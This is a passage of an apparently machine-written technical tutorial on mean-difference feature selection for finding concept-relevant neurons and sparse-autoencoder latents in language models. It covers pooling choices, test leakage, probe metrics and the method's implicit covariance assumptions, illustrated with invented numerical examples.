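# Mean-difference feature selection as a baseline for finding concept-relevant features in language model activations

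## What has to be found, and in which set of features

Mean-difference feature selection is a method for finding the parts of a language model's internal state associated with a chosen concept, such as toxicity, the French language or the names of politicians. A researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, averages every internal quantity over each group, and keeps the few quantities whose two averages differ most. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, use the method both as a working tool and as a baseline that more elaborate methods should beat, because it needs only averaging and sorting.

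### Activations, tokens and labelled texts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called its activation or hidden state, and each coordinate of that vector is a neuron. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, worked mainly with multilingual BERT, an older model that has 768 neurons at each layer, compared with thousands in current models.

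In models that generate text, information moves only forwards along the sentence. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at the token "bar" is the same in both, because the words that settle its meaning come later. The choice of token therefore matters. Some researchers use the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it, and others merge the values of all tokens into one.

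The concept is specified only by labelled texts. For toxicity, these would be toxic messages (the positives) and ordinary ones (the negatives). *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such a collection in five languages. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

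Choosing the negatives takes as much care as choosing the positives. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for a politician neuron. If every text in the dataset is a person's name, the search cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one that is active on all political content. If the negatives are random tokens instead, it cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

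### Why one neuron is seldom one concept

A list of neurons would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. Some seem to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that are active on one kind of text, such as Python code, and apparently on little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated properties is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Suppose a single neuron records one property as +1 and another as −1. If each property occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text out of 10,000. The neuron's value is misleading only in those texts, where it is zero,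 as if neither property were present. The network has stored two properties in one neuron, but a person inspecting it finds that its value changes with two unrelated things. Even without superposition, properties look mixed when their directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in the hope of undoing this mixing. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer vector *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

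*z* = σ(*x*W_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = *z*W_dec + b_dec.

Each entry of *z* is a latent. The function σ sets small values to zero, and training rewards a reconstruction x̂ close to *x* while penalising the number of nonzero latents. The activation is therefore approximated by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, the rows of W_dec, each multiplied by the value of its latent. One SAE that Gallifant and colleagues tried on a model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, has 16,384 latents for an activation of 2,048 numbers. In their main experiments they chose SAEs with about 100 latents active at a time.

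Few researchers need to train their own SAE. Google's Gemma Scope collection supplies more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the second edition, described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An SAE's developers choose how many latents it has, so that number is not a count of the concepts in the model. Training uses no labels, so the latents come without names, and researchers still have to find out which ones are associated with toxicity.

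In Gemma 2 2B, an SAE removed much of the mixing between topics, but not all of it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 50 neurons with the highest average activation for each of four news topics and measured how much the four lists overlapped. About 30% of the neurons were common to all four topics. When they used the latents of a 16,000-entry SAE instead, the overlap fell to roughly 10%.

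Neurons may still be a good set of features to search, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, which makes neurons comparable to SAE latents. They picked units by estimated effect on the output, not by class averages. They also measured neurons inside each layer's feed-forward block, directly after its nonlinear step. In a first comparison, using the block's outputs instead gave sets about a hundred times as large. Where neurons are measured may therefore matter as much as whether they are used at all.

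### Thousands of candidates, a few hundred texts

Neurons and latents can be selected in the same way. Each is a feature, a coordinate with a value for every token, so it can be averaged and ranked. Selection is difficult because there are far more features than labelled texts. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides 144 training texts per concept, half of them positive. The selected list should also be short enough for a person to read. Gallifant and colleagues kept 10, 20 or 50 latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues kept 16 when they wanted a classifier that is easy to interpret.

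Trying every possible list of features is infeasible. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁵ ways to choose 20 latents from 16,384, and Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in general as the numbers grow. Practical methods mostly score each feature separately, sort by score, and keep the top N. This can work if a small number of features carry the concept, which Kantamneni and colleagues state as a hypothesis.

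The other problem is that latents can pass a statistical test by chance. If none of 16,384 latents were related to toxicity, about 800 would still pass at the usual 5% level.

### Three procedures that share a name

"Mean difference" refers in this literature to three procedures, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

*Ranking neurons* uses the model's own activations. The researcher scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its two class averages and keeps the N neurons with the highest scores. Antverg and Belinkov introduced a version of this called Probeless.

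*Ranking SAE latents* requires passing each activation through the SAE's encoder before averaging, so that each score belongs to a latent. Kantamneni and colleagues select latents this way, and Gallifant and colleagues use the same rule as a baseline that they call Mean-Diff.

*The difference-in-means direction*, or DiffMean in AxBench, drops nothing. It is the whole vector

w = (average activation over positives) − (average activation over negatives).

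To detect the concept in a new activation, one takes the activation's dot product with w. To steer the model towards the concept, one adds a multiple of w to its activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the mean difference a widely used estimator of steering directions.

The direction uses the whole mean-difference vector, while neuron ranking keeps only its largest coordinates. The latent ranking can't be computed from this vector, because the encoder is not linear. For example, suppose a latent is zero until its input exceeds 2, and equals its input above that. If the input is 0 on one text and 3 on another, the latent's average value is 1.5, but applying the encoder to the average input, also 1.5, gives zero.

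Only latent ranking needs a dictionary, so the fair comparison is with other ways of using the same SAE. Gallifant and colleagues, for example, train one classifier on all latents and another on the 20 with the largest mean difference. Both classifiers use SAE features, so the result bears on how many latents to keep and how to prepare them. Testing whether the SAE was worth having requires a comparison with a method that does not use a dictionary, such as neuron ranking, the difference-in-means direction or a classifier on the raw activations. Wu and colleagues found that DiffMean outperforms SAEs on their benchmark, but their DiffMean is the whole direction, so the finding is not evidence for ranking latents by mean difference.

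### Probes, AUROC and macro F1

A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from activations. For example, given the hidden state at the last token of a message, it might return a 0.93 probability that the message is toxic. A probe can take as input every neuron, every latent, or only the N selected features. The standard way to grade a selection is to train a probe on the selected features alone and test it on texts that weren't used in the selection.

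Two measures of a probe's quality recur. The first is AUROC (some papers write AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two toxic messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the toxic message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a cutoff score between toxic and harmless.

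F1 does need that line. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic messages that the probe flags). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. If 10 out of 100 messages are toxic and a probe flags 10 messages, 6 of them correctly, F1 is 0.60 for the toxic class and about 0.96 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is then 0.78, although the probe classifies 92% of the messages correctly.

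Precision and recall also hint at what a feature responds to. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to a concept broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French.

### Detecting, explaining and changing

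People may select features to detect the concept in new texts, to explain how the model represents it, or to change what the model does. A set of features that works for one of these aims can fail for another.

Detection is the least demanding goal, because the selected features only have to carry information about the label. That does not show that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

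A list of latents meant as an explanation also has to make sense to a reader. For the simple task of recognising whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents with the largest mean difference and had a language model describe each one from the texts on which it is active. One description was "mentions of living rooms", and another was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second latent may well help a probe on that dataset, since it evidently correlates with something about the positive sentences, but anyone who took the list as an account of how the model represents living rooms would be misled.

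To change a model's behaviour, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations (steering) or remove the feature (ablation), then see how the output changes. How well a method or feature detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. In AxBench, the linear probe ranked second of twelve methods at detecting concepts but eleventh at steering, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that latents which closely track the input are relatively ineffective for steering even when they look relevant. Conversely, Antverg and Belinkov found that ranking neurons by their class averages did not excel when they trained probes on the chosen neurons, but it more often selected neurons that the model uses than two rankings derived from probes did.

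## Computing the mean-difference ranking and keeping the top N

Suppose a researcher wants the 20 SAE latents that go most closely with toxicity. She gives every latent one value per text and then computes a score for each latent *i*:

*d_i* = | (1/|C⁺|) Σ_{x∈C⁺} F_x(i) − (1/|C⁻|) Σ_{x∈C⁻} F_x(i) |

Here C⁺ is the set of toxic training texts, C⁻ is the set of harmless ones, and F_x(i) is the value of latent *i* on text x. She sorts the latents by the difference between their average values on the two sets and keeps the top 20. The same formula works for neurons.

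Gallifant et al. and Kantamneni et al. both use this formula. It leaves several choices open, such as where in the model to measure and how to turn a text of many tokens into one value per latent, and the published versions differ mainly in these choices.

### Setting test texts aside first

The ranking uses the labels, so it is part of training even though no classifier exists yet. The researcher has to set her test texts aside before computing the ranking.

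Including the test texts when ranking latents can inflate a probe's test accuracy. Suppose 16,384 latents are unrelated to toxicity and each has a 50% chance of being active on any given text. With five toxic texts and five harmless ones, about 16 of these latents (16,384 ÷ 2¹⁰) will by chance be active on all the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones. If a researcher ranks latents on all ten texts, those 16 will come out on top. A probe trained on them using six of the texts will classify the other four correctly, but it would be right only half the time on new texts. In cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, the researcher has to recompute the ranking each time without the texts in the part being tested.

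In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. One of their datasets contained several ChatGPT-4o answers to the same question. They kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test set would have contained near-copies of training examples.

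Kantamneni and colleagues computed the class averages on training prompts only, but they used test results to choose N and to decide which SAEs to use. They acknowledge this as a slight leak of test data. It probably matters little, because they based both choices on trends across many datasets, so noise in any one dataset had little influence.

The labelled examples may also need filtering. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for spam in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using only emails that the model classified correctly when asked whether they were spam. If the model mistakes a spam email for an ordinary one, its activations may not represent the email as spam, in which case including it would reduce the difference between the class averages.

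### Choosing a layer and encoding the activations

The researcher next runs the model on every training text and records the activations at one layer. Nobody knows in advance which layer represents a concept best, so researchers usually try several. Gallifant and colleagues used an early, a middle and a late layer of each model (layers 9, 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B). Kantamneni and colleagues compared layers using ordinary probes on the raw activations, and chose layer 20 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Those probes did not use an SAE, so the chosen layers may not be the best ones for SAE latents.

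For neurons, it also matters where in the layer they are measured. Like Arora and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues measured neurons directly after the feed-forward block's nonlinear step. That step acts on each neuron separately, which makes properties more likely to line up with single neurons. The same is not true of the hidden state's individual dimensions, because one could rotate the hidden state and adjust the model's weights to match without changing what the model computes.

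They checked this on two-word phrases such as "social security". They took the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each one alone, and then repeated the procedure on random mixtures of neurons. The best 50 single neurons predicted the phrases better than the best 50 mixtures.

If the researcher uses an SAE, it has to match the model and layer, and she passes each token's activation through its encoder. Some tokens are better left out. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, skips the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or pad it to a fixed length, because some SAEs were not trained on them. For a task on recognising programming languages, it also drops the first 150 characters of each file, which often hold a licence notice rather than code.

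### Merging the tokens of a text

Each latent now has a value for every token, but the formula uses one value per text, so the researcher has to pool the token values. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2 on a message of five tokens. The pooled value is 8 if she takes the sum, 1.6 if she takes the mean, 6 if she takes the maximum and 2 if she uses only the last token. These choices can produce different rankings from the same activations.

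Gallifant and colleagues *sum* each latent's values over all tokens in a text. This counts every occurrence, but the result grows with the length of the text. For example, if toxic messages average 40 tokens and harmless ones 20, a latent with the value 0.5 on every token has class averages of 20 and 10, so its score is 10. A latent with the value 6 on one token of each toxic message and zero everywhere else scores only 6. A researcher who sums should therefore check that the two classes contain texts of similar length.

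*Averaging* removes this effect, but it dilutes a concept that appears only briefly. A value of 6 on one token of a 200-token text becomes 0.03. *Taking the maximum* preserves the 6, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high value by chance.

The evidence is mixed on which of these two works better. Karvonen and colleagues tried both and chose averaging because it was slightly more accurate. *AbsTopK* (2025), which introduces another kind of SAE, reports the same preference, but on very similar tasks and settings, so it adds little independent support. Both papers cut texts off at 128 tokens, which limits how far averaging can dilute a signal. Tillman and Mossing, whose tasks included detecting harassment and violence, took the maximum. They also found that averaging raw activations, after scaling each to the same norm, did much worse than using the last token alone.

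Kantamneni and colleagues mainly use the *last token*, and note that most probing studies do the same. This token's activation can draw on the whole text, but it also depends on how the text ends. In one of their datasets, of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. One of the three latents with the largest mean difference was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

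Pooling also limits what a researcher can conclude about a feature. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, after averaging over a French text, a researcher cannot tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. Telling them apart requires going back to the individual tokens.

### Averaging, subtracting and sorting

The rest of the ranking is arithmetic. The following table gives invented pooled values of four latents on three toxic and three harmless texts.

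| Latent | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | Toxic average | Harmless average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 60, 40, 56 | 50, 44, 44 | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| C | 0, 0, 1.5 | 3, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The order is B, A, C, D. With N = 1, the researcher would keep only B, even though one toxic text has a B value of 40, lower than that of any of the three harmless texts. The best cutoffs on B, between 50 and 56, classify five of the six texts correctly, while any cutoff between 0 and 3 on A classifies all six correctly.

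B ranks first because its values are large, so even a modest relative difference between the classes is large in absolute terms. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this weakness in their own use of the formula, and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a version that puts all latents on a common scale before subtracting.

Taking the absolute value lets features that mark the absence of a concept rank highly, and these can be as informative as features that mark its presence. Latent C is more active on harmless texts, so without the absolute value its difference would be −2.5 and it would rank last. With N = 3, the researcher would keep D instead. Yet C separates these six texts perfectly, since its activation is below 2 on all the toxic texts and at least 2 on all the harmless ones.

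This also happens with real latents. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to decide whether a historical figure is male. They trained a one-latent probe on each of the top 128 latents. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.89, and its latent was described as "references to female individuals".

The researcher should still record the sign of each difference. The classifier in the next step learns the direction during training, but anyone who reads the list or plans to steer the model with C needs to know that C is more active on harmless texts.

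The formula divides each class total by the size of that class, so having many more harmless texts than toxic ones does not by itself distort the score. But the average of a very small class is unreliable. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some of their spam probes on 1,750 ordinary emails and only one to ten spam emails. With a single spam email, the spam average is just that email's values, so if it advertises watches, latents for watches may score as highly as latents for spam.

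### Training a classifier on the N features

The researcher now trains a logistic regression on the N selected features alone. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w_i F(i)))),

where p is the estimated probability that the text is toxic and the sum runs over the N selected features. Training sets the weights w_i and the constant b. A latent like C gets a negative weight.

Most researchers add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise in the training data. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and it shrinks all the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, and it sets some weights to exactly zero, so the finished probe may use fewer than N features. Kantamneni and colleagues use L1, consistent with their hypothesis that a few latents carry the concept. Tillman and Mossing also use L1 for latents, but saw no difference in performance when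 they changed the type of penalty.

Researchers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, again without looking at the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues compared ten strengths. They held back a fifth of the training data for datasets with more than 128 training examples, and used cross-validation for most smaller ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the strength in advance for their main results, because they had only a handful of positive examples and could not spare any for comparing strengths.

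The regression can give a poor latent in the list a weight near zero, so the presence of B does little harm if A is there too. It cannot recover a latent that the ranking left out. That makes the choice of N important, and published values range widely:

| Source | Pooling | N | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | sum | 10, 20 or 50 | logistic regression |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last token; maximum in one further test | mostly 16 or 128 | logistic regression, L1 |
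| Tillman and Mossing | maximum | about 1,000 of 512,000 | logistic regression, L1 |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | average, maximum, last token, or a weighted average | 1,024 | logistic regression, L1 |

Finally, the researcher applies the finished probe to the test texts. She pools their tokens in the same way, looks up the N features she already chose instead of ranking the features again, and computes the AUROC or F1.

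### Top N per dataset and top N per token

Gallifant and colleagues also test a method with a confusingly similar name, which keeps the N largest latents *at each token*, sets the rest to zero, and then sums over the tokens.

Suppose a message has two tokens and an SAE has four latents, with the values (5, 1, 0, 3) on the first token and (0, 4, 2, 3) on the second. Summing over the tokens gives (5, 5, 2, 6). Keeping only the top latent at each token before summing gives (5, 4, 0, 0). The fourth latent has the largest sum in the first case but drops to zero in the second because it is never the highest at either token.

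This procedure does not use the labels, so it cannot favour latents that are associated with toxicity. Because different tokens keep different latents, the classifier still receives a vector with one entry for every latent in the SAE. Mean-difference selection chooses N latents once, from the whole training set, and uses the same N for every text. A paper that reports results for "top 20" or "top 50" may mean either procedure, so it is worth checking which.

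Some SAEs have a similar rule built in. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained keeps the 64 largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether a given latent is active depends on the values of all the others. After training, they replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, which let them compute each latent separately. After selection, a monitoring system that uses 1,000 latents therefore does not have to compute the other half a million.

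### What the ranking costs

The ranking requires no training or tuning, and the same data always produce the same list. With 1,024 texts and 16,384 latents, it takes about 17 million additions and one sort, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The researcher can keep a running total for each latent and class instead of storing the pooled values. Running the language model over the texts takes far more computation, as does training an SAE if no suitable one exists.

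Karvonen and colleagues timed a complete test, including the probes, on 35 classification tasks. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it took about three minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after 15 minutes of preparation that they could reuse for other SAEs.

### More than two classes

The formula compares two averages, so it needs a yes-or-no label. For this reason, Gallifant and colleagues left mean-difference selection out of their comparison on tasks with many classes.

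The usual remedy is to compare each class with all the others. To find latents for French in texts from five languages, the researcher treats the French texts as positives and the texts in the other four languages as negatives, then repeats this for each language. Gurnee and colleagues turned all their multi-class labels into binary tasks this way. Karvonen and colleagues do the same, but use at most five classes at a time so that positives make up at least a fifth of the examples.

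Another option is to sum the mean differences between pairs of classes. Antverg and Belinkov sum the absolute differences over all pairs, which gives a single ranking for an attribute such as grammatical gender or tense. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, sum only the pairs that include the class of interest, which gives a separate ranking for each class.

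The one-against-the-rest score and the rule of Lo and colleagues can disagree. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on French texts, 0 on German and 4 on Russian, with equal numbers of texts in each language. The German and Russian texts together average 2, so the neuron's one-against-the-rest score for French is zero. The rule of Lo and colleagues gives it |2 − 0| + |2 − 4| = 4. The neuron responds differently to French than to either of the other languages, but French lies in the middle, so no single cutoff separates it from both. The score of zero is therefore more useful for choosing the inputs of a linear probe.

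### From neurons to SAE latents

When Antverg and Belinkov introduced Probeless in 2021, researchers usually trained a probe, used it to rank neurons, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed with the top neurons. A good result could therefore come from a good ranking or just a good probe. Probeless avoids this confusion by ranking neurons without a probe. Lo and colleagues later used it to choose which neurons to remove from small language models.

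Gurnee and colleagues gave the mean difference a smaller role in 2023, using it to choose which neurons to analyze with slower methods. One of these methods finds the provably best set of neurons when N is small. Running them on every neuron would have taken too long, so they first kept only the neurons with the largest mean difference.

In work on SAEs, this preliminary filter became the only selection step. Karvonen and colleagues adopted it because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it performed about as well as more complex methods. Tillman and Mossing also credit Gurnee and colleagues, while Gallifant and colleagues cite an earlier blog post by Kantamneni and colleagues. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), SAEBench has since added a second test of this kind, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues.

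## Checking what the score assumes, and whether it is clustering

Gallifant and colleagues describe mean-difference selection inconsistently. In the appendix that gives the formula, they call it "a supervised feature selection approach". In a later appendix, they say that a classifier on all of an SAE's latents did better than one on the top 20 because the full classifier's features are "learned through supervision", whereas the top 20 come from "naive clustering".

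The baseline uses the labels, contrary to the later description, so any weakness it has doesn't come from ignoring them. That description still points to a real limitation. The score depends only on the two class averages, so it ignores how much a feature varies within a class and how features vary together.

### Where the labels come in

A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled examples into groups of similar ones. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts from k provisional centres and assigns each example to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

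The difference from mean-difference selection shows up in four invented texts with two latents:

| Text | Latent for Russian | Latent for insults |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, toxic | 10 | 3 |
| Russian, harmless | 10 | 0 |
| English, toxic | 0 | 3 |
| English, harmless | 0 | 0 |

The best two-group split under the k-means criterion separates the Russian texts from the English ones. The squared distances from the texts to their group's average add up to 9 for this split and 100 for a split by toxicity. With toxicity labels, mean-difference selection gives the Russian latent a score of 0 and the insult latent a score of 3. Relabeling the same texts by language changes these scores to 10 and 0 but doesn't change the k-means result.

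The labels fix the groups before any computation begins, so the method is supervised and does no clustering. The contrast with features "learned through supervision" is also weaker than it sounds, because the researcher then trains a logistic regression on the top 20 latents with the same labels. The full classifier differs in that its regression receives every latent.

In their survey *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) note that people usually associate clustering with unsupervised learning. They also describe clustering features instead of examples, and replacing each group of similar features with its average. Mean-difference selection doesn't do this either, so two near-duplicate latents with high scores both stay on the list.

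The description is partly right, because the score treats each class as if it were one cluster, summarised by its average, or centroid. The word "naive" is also fair. In machine learning it usually describes a method that treats features as unrelated to each other, as naive Bayes classifiers do, and a latent's mean-difference score does not depend on the other latents.

### The classifier behind the score

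One can make the comparison with centroids exact. A nearest-centroid classifier, such as scikit-learn's *NearestCentroid*, stores the average of each class and assigns a new example to the class whose average is closer. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average feature vectors of the positives and the negatives. Writing out the two squared distances and cancelling what they share shows that a text x is closer to m⁺ when

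(m⁺ − m⁻) · (x − (m⁺ + m⁻)/2) > 0.

Feature *i* therefore has the weight m⁺_i − m⁻_i, and its mean-difference score is the absolute value of that weight. Top-N selection keeps the N features with the largest absolute weights in this classifier. It also preserves as much of the distance between the two class averages as any N features can, because the squared distance is the sum of the squared scores.

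Tyagi and Heimersheim used a closely related classifier on raw activations. They compared each new activation with the two class averages using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method from statistics, starts from the same two averages but uses the weights

w = S⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻).

S is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance around its class average, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together within a class. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the weight of features that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. It also lets one feature cancel noise in another.

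The invented latents A and B from the worked example above show how much this can matter. Latent A has the values 4, 5 and 3 on the toxic texts and 0 on all the harmless ones, and B has 60, 40 and 56 against 50, 44 and 44. The nearest-centroid weights are 4 for A and 6 for B. They misclassify the second toxic text, where B is only 40:

4 × (5 − 2) + 6 × (40 − 49) = −42.

Within the classes, A has a variance of 0.5, B has a variance of 62, and their covariance is −4. With these values, discriminant analysis weights A at about 18.1 and B at about 1.3, and it classifies all six texts correctly.

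The two sets of weights are proportional if S is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that within a class all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. A researcher who ranks features by the raw difference implicitly assumes this. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2026) states the same condition for a more general formula that allows the two classes to have different covariance matrices. Under that formula, plain subtraction gives the best separation when both matrices are multiples of the identity.

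The assumption has two parts, and equal variance is the easier one to drop. If features vary independently within each class but by different amounts, the researcher can divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation. This gives the same order as Fisher's criterion, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Guyon and Elisseeff report that this ranking is optimal for Fisher's discriminant analysis when the covariance matrix is diagonal. The F-statistic, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried on neurons, is a similar ratio.

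SAE latents are unlikely to have equal variances. A latent that takes the value 5 on 1% of texts and zero on the rest has a variance of about 0.25. If it took the value 5 on half the texts, its variance would be 6.25, or 25 times as large.

The logistic regression that follows the ranking doesn't make either assumption. It fits all N weights together, much as discriminant analysis does. The assumptions therefore affect the finished probe only through the features that the ranking discards. In the next three examples, it discards the wrong ones.

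### Noise that two latents share

Let y be 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones, and let n be noise unrelated to toxicity. Suppose one latent is f₁ = y + n and another is f₂ = n. If the researcher sums latents over all tokens, n could be text length.

The average of f₁ differs by 1 between the classes, but the average of f₂ is the same in both, so the ranking gives f₂ a score of zero and drops it. Yet f₁ − f₂ = y, so a classifier that used both latents would never make a mistake.

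The loss can be large. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, f₁ alone has an AUROC of about 0.59, not much better than guessing. Discriminant analysis would keep f₂, giving f₁ and f₂ weights in the ratio 9.1 to −9 if each latent also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1.

Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a similar case to examine whether it is safe to filter features one at a time before training a classifier that uses them together. They concluded that the filter can discard valuable features, because a feature that is useless alone can substantially improve the classifier's performance when combined with another.

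Features that do score well raise a related problem. Suppose two features each average −1 on one class and 1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Both have a score of 2, but what the second one adds depends on how their noise is related:

- If the noise is independent, averaging the two features separates the classes better than either one alone, by a factor of √2.
- If the noise is identical, the second feature adds nothing.
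- If the noise in one is exactly the opposite of the noise in the other, it cancels in the sum, and the classes separate perfectly.

The scores are the same in all three cases, so the ranking can't distinguish a redundant latent from one that would make the probe perfect.

How serious this is depends on what the list is for. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish features that are *relevant* to a label from features that are *useful* for predicting it. In the first example, f₂ is useful but has no connection to toxicity. Leaving it out makes a detector much worse, but someone who wants to know which latents are associated with toxicity would probably prefer not to see it on the list.

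### A label that depends on a combination

Suppose the positives are product reviews in which the star rating contradicts the text. One latent is on (has the value 1) when the rating is high, and another is on when the text is favourable. A review is positive if exactly one of the two latents is on, a pattern known as exclusive-or. If all four combinations are equally common, the data look like this:

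| Rating latent | Text latent | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Each latent is on in half of the contradictory reviews and half of the consistent ones, so both latents score zero, even though together they completely determine the label.

Unlike the shared-noise example, this one is not a reason to give logistic regression the whole dictionary. Logistic regression on these two latents also fails, because no weighted sum of them puts both contradictory combinations on one side of a cutoff and both consistent ones on the other. At best it gets three of the four combinations right. Discriminant analysis fails too, because both class averages are the same and so w is zero.

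A linear method needs another feature that represents the combination. The SAE may already have one, such as a latent for sarcasm or for mistaken ratings, which mean-difference selection would have a good chance of finding. If not, the researcher can construct one. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest adding products of features suspected of interacting. Here the product of the two latents is 1 in half of the consistent reviews and 0 in all the contradictory ones, so its score is 0.5. The label then equals the sum of the two latents minus twice their product. But the ranking would still drop the two original latents, and the product alone does not distinguish contradictory reviews from those with a low rating and an unfavourable text, because it is 0 for both. Trying every product is also impractical, since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs.

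### A concept with many kinds of text

Toxic messages include insults, threats, slurs and much else. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and each has its own latent that takes the value 5 on that kind and 0 on every other text. Each latent then averages 0.5 over the toxic texts and 0 over the harmless ones, so its score is 0.5.

Now suppose another latent responds to a formatting detail. It has the value 1 on 80% of the toxic texts and on 20% of the harmless ones, which gives it a score of 0.6. With N = 1, the researcher would keep the formatting latent, which classifies 80% of the texts correctly if the classes are the same size. If there were ten such formatting latents, they would fill a top-10 list and exclude the ten latents that together would have classified every text correctly.

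This happens because, when a latent is zero on all the negatives, its score is its average value when active multiplied by the share of positives on which it is active. A value of 5 on a tenth of the positives counts the same as a value of 0.5 on all of them. The ranking therefore favours latents that are active throughout the class over latents that identify one part of it with certainty.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes things worse in this example, because the ratio is about 0.5 for each of the ten specific latents and 1.5 for the formatting latent. Increasing N works better. With one formatting latent, N = 11 includes all ten specific latents.

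SAEs can produce this pattern by themselves because a larger dictionary often divides a broad concept among several narrower latents (feature splitting). Formatting is also a risk in practice. In the dataset of human and AI-written texts that Kantamneni and colleagues used, a latent for full stops was among the top three.

Clustering would also have helped here. The ranking fails because it treats all the toxic texts as a single cluster, with an average of 0.5 on each of the ten latents. No real message matches that average, which is one-tenth insult, one-tenth threat and so on. If the researcher had first divided the toxic texts into ten clusters and compared each with the harmless texts, each specific latent would have scored 5 in its own comparison.

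### When the assumption does little harm

These examples are constructed, and in many real tasks a wrong assumption about covariance may change little. The easiest case is a concept that one latent matches closely. *A is for Absorption* (2024) covers a task of this kind, comparing two ways to find the latent that detects whether a word starts with a given letter. One trains a logistic regression on the raw activations and takes the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the regression's weights. The other trains a linear probe on the latents with an L1 penalty and takes the latent with the largest positive weight.

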